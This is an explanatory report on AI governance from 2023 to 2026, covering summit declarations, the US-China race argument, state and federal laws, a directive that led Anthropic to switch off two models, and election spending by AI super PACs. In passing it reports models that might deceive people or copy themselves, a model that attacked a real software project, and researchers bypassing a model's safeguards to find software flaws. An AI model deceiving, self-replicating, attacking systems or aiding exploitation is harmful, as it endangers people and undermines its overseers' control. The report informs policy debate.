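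The Argument's poll suggests that fear of extinction from AI had almost no influence on voters' priorities in early summer. But voters did act on their opposition to data centres, which they voted against in almost every place that had a local measure on them in November. In March, 65 percent of Americans had told Quinnipiac that they would oppose a data centre in their community, and 24 percent that they would support one. Among the opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

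## How governments and political parties took up the debate

Voters can keep a data centre out of their town, but only governments can set rules for AI models. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In February 2026, 87 countries endorsed a declaration on AI that does not contain the word "risk".

### Four summits

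Both texts came from a series of international meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park.

| Summit | Who signed | US | China | Gravest danger mentioned | Main hopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Public services, science, climate |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Yes | No | "Severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight | Innovation and inclusion, alongside safety |
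| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Risks to "information integrity" | Access, jobs, sustainable growth |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None | Wide adoption, growth, skills |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase is the loss-of-control argument in diplomatic language. The declaration came five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction but did not mention extinction, and the governments promised only to study the risks and cooperate.

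The ministers' texts from Seoul, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describe models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The ministers also hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit for deciding when a model's risks become severe.

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no such thresholds. It commends the earlier summits' work on safety, then turns to jobs, energy use and the dominance of a few companies. The summit was not simply a victory for industry, since critics like Gebru had been raising those subjects for years.

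At Bletchley in 2023, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's risks. Their language was milder at the New Delhi summit. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), posted by India's embassy in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and describes deepening understanding of "potential security aspects" as still important.

### Why the language changed

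The most visible cause was the new American government. Vice President JD Vance went to the Paris summit to talk about opportunity, and told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

But the agenda had begun to widen before he arrived. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) noted that the French organisers had added tracks on work, innovation and culture. They warned that the series might lose its focus, and pointed out that later hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in AI safety.

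Membership also mattered, because most of the countries that joined later do not build the most capable models and have more reason to ask for access to them than for limits on them. Hosts also wanted investment, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from the Delhi meeting at $200 billion.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to "excessive regulation", while a British spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name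 better reflected the institute's focus on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

The institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. For example, it investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in July 2026. The new name, with "security" in it, was partly a way to keep studying dangerous AI without using a word the new American government disliked.

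### The race argument

Vance also said in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The word "won" assumes a race. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. If American companies don't build superintelligence, a rival, usually meaning China, will build it anyway.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage.
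3. A country that slows down alone therefore hands that advantage to its rival and makes things worse.

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can help to start one, since each side hears the other's speeches. They argued that a real race would tempt both sides to cut corners on safety and might lead to conflict.

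AI companies are in a race, but it is less clear that the American and Chinese governments are, despite the common argument that the race is now a fact, whoever started it. China's national plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services, although the heads of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are aiming for AGI or beyond. People have misjudged rivals before. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one.

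Chinese companies' models are not far behind American ones in quality. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

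The lag also depends partly on what Americans do. Chinese laboratories have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. One of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones, so an American slowdown might slow China too, though nobody knows by how much.

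The argument that "a rival will build it anyway" is probably right in the long run, but it isn't a reason to reject every delay. Gould and Bostock estimated that a compulsory 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which would use up about four months of a seven-month lead. A halt of several years by the United States alone would last much longer than that lead.

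The claim of decisive advantage rests on analogies like Aschenbrenner's comparison with the hydrogen bomb, but the history of the atomic bomb gives it less support. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it could not turn them into lasting dominance or stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligence might be more useful than a bomb, because it could speed up research of every kind. But a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent supremacy would have a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres first, which is one way a race could lead to the conflict that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

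The race argument depends on the unstated assumption that the winner will control what it has built, and this is its weakest point. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it makes no difference which country loses control of its machine. The argument should therefore persuade only people who are fairly confident that their own side can align the system and who trust the other side less. Amodei meets both conditions, but Anthropic's own head of alignment science, who says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, has less reason for such confidence.

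The argument also doesn't rule out slowing down together. Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" at the UN needs a further premise, such as that China would cheat and nobody would notice. Rivals can agree on some things, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was a start, though it required little of either country and neither can check that the other is complying.

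### Federal orders and state laws

Two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden had signed an executive order that required companies training very large models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden could act quickly, and Trump could undo the order himself, because executive orders need no vote in Congress.

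SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, divided experts, with Hinton and Bengio supporting it and LeCun and Ng opposing it. Bareis and colleagues report that critics complained such bills steered policy towards speculative threats, and quote the bill's reference to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

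He then asked a panel of academics for advice, and a year later signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who report safety concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

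Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, has since hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the panel's three leaders. His hiring shows how hard it can be to separate experts from companies, though it doesn't discredit the panel's advice.

Some federal politicians have tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Trump signed an order against such laws that December, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a milder House proposal from June 2026, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI.

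### The June directive

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before release. He had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order was voluntary and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), expressly disclaims any intention to license models.

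Ten days later, a government order nevertheless led Anthropic to switch off two models. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

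In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that much weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about failed safeguards and computing power for its tests. The government thus obtained through a single letter much of what the order of 2 June had only requested, though Anthropic had let it test earlier models too.

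The government never published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the directive probably relied on a 2018 law that lets officials privately tell a company it needs an export licence. Officials had often used that power to keep chip-making equipment from particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The article also mentions speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because the government didn't publish its reasons.

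The order shows that the administration was worried about who might use the model. If officials had feared that the model itself might escape control, barring foreigners would have made no sense, because it could escape just as easily from an American user.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had just given a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The directive didn't count as such a restriction because it came three days after the release.

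### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, two weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. An Associated Press story published in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), reports that several employees of AI companies, including a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the bill but thought it unlikely to pass.

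The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is vague, since by that autumn AI already exceeded nearly everyone at mathematics and nobody called it superintelligent. The second describes the real worry better, but a regulator could not safely test for it by letting a system make the attempt.

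More cautious politicians also acted. Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan. Both are possible presidential candidates.

### Europe and China

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the draft was mainly about present harms. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict rules for software used in hiring, lending and policing. After ChatGPT, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, although France and Germany tried to soften them, partly to protect European start-ups. Developers of the most powerful models must now assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's preamble repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control", which governments had agreed on at Bletchley, so at least one summit influenced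 legislation.

European leaders have since become less enthusiastic about regulation. In Paris both Macron and von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Its powers over the makers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026. Critics who feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms could cite the different treatment of these two sets of rules, though companies' complaints about cost explain the proposed delay more directly.

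China regulates what AI may say to its citizens more strictly than any Western government does. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment. Official safety guidance from 2024 also lists AI escaping human control as a future danger.

Abroad, China promotes open-source AI as a benefit to every country (Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025), and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Giving models away also wins users for Chinese companies that cannot buy enough chips. China has signed more of the summit texts than its reputation in Washington would suggest, though those texts required nothing of it.

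### Which arguments became law

By early December 2026 the main arguments about AI had fared very differently with legislators:

| Argument | Where it became binding | Who pressed for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased software harms people now | EU rules on high-risk uses; Colorado's discrimination law | Researchers and civil rights groups |
| People could misuse or lose control of the strongest models | EU rules on systemic risk; state laws in California and New York | AI safety researchers and some companies |
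| Chatbots can harm children | California's 2025 law on companion chatbots | Parents |
| America must stay ahead of China | US export controls on chips | Security officials, against Nvidia's wishes |
| Data centres burden their neighbours | Local bans and zoning rules | Voters |
| AI will cause mass unemployment | Almost nowhere | Unions and some economists |
| Superintelligence is too dangerous to build | Nowhere | Campaigners and some AI company staff |

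Voters got their way most clearly where they could decide a question themselves. Congress had passed no safety standards, though 86 percent of Americans said they would support them even if they slowed development. The experts' influence is easiest to see in California and Brussels, but they disagreed about SB 1047, so Newsom would have been following some experts' advice whether he signed or vetoed it.

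Companies seldom decided whether a government would act, but they did much to limit how far it went. California's law became milder between 2024 and 2025, and Trump's order became narrower between May and June 2026, both times after companies and others objected. SB 53, the 2025 version of California's law, might have been the better law anyway. The remaining requirements were mostly to publish and report information, which cost a large company little. They are still worth having because they make outsiders less dependent on warnings from insiders.

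### Money and the midterms

Technology companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws by giving to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours regulation.

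Super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the election, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races already called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White adds that they also backed winners in races those candidates would have won without the money.

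*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had an obvious interest in saying so. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but Republicans did badly generally that night, and the figures combine AI and cryptocurrency money. The results show that $250 million could not prevent a national swing, but they don't establish that voters punished candidates for taking the money.

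The groups themselves seem to have noticed that AI was unpopular. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that they were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races.

Democrats won control of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a national standard and tougher oversight, but expects states to keep their differing rules. The Sanders bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in January. If its sponsors reintroduce it, it will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.
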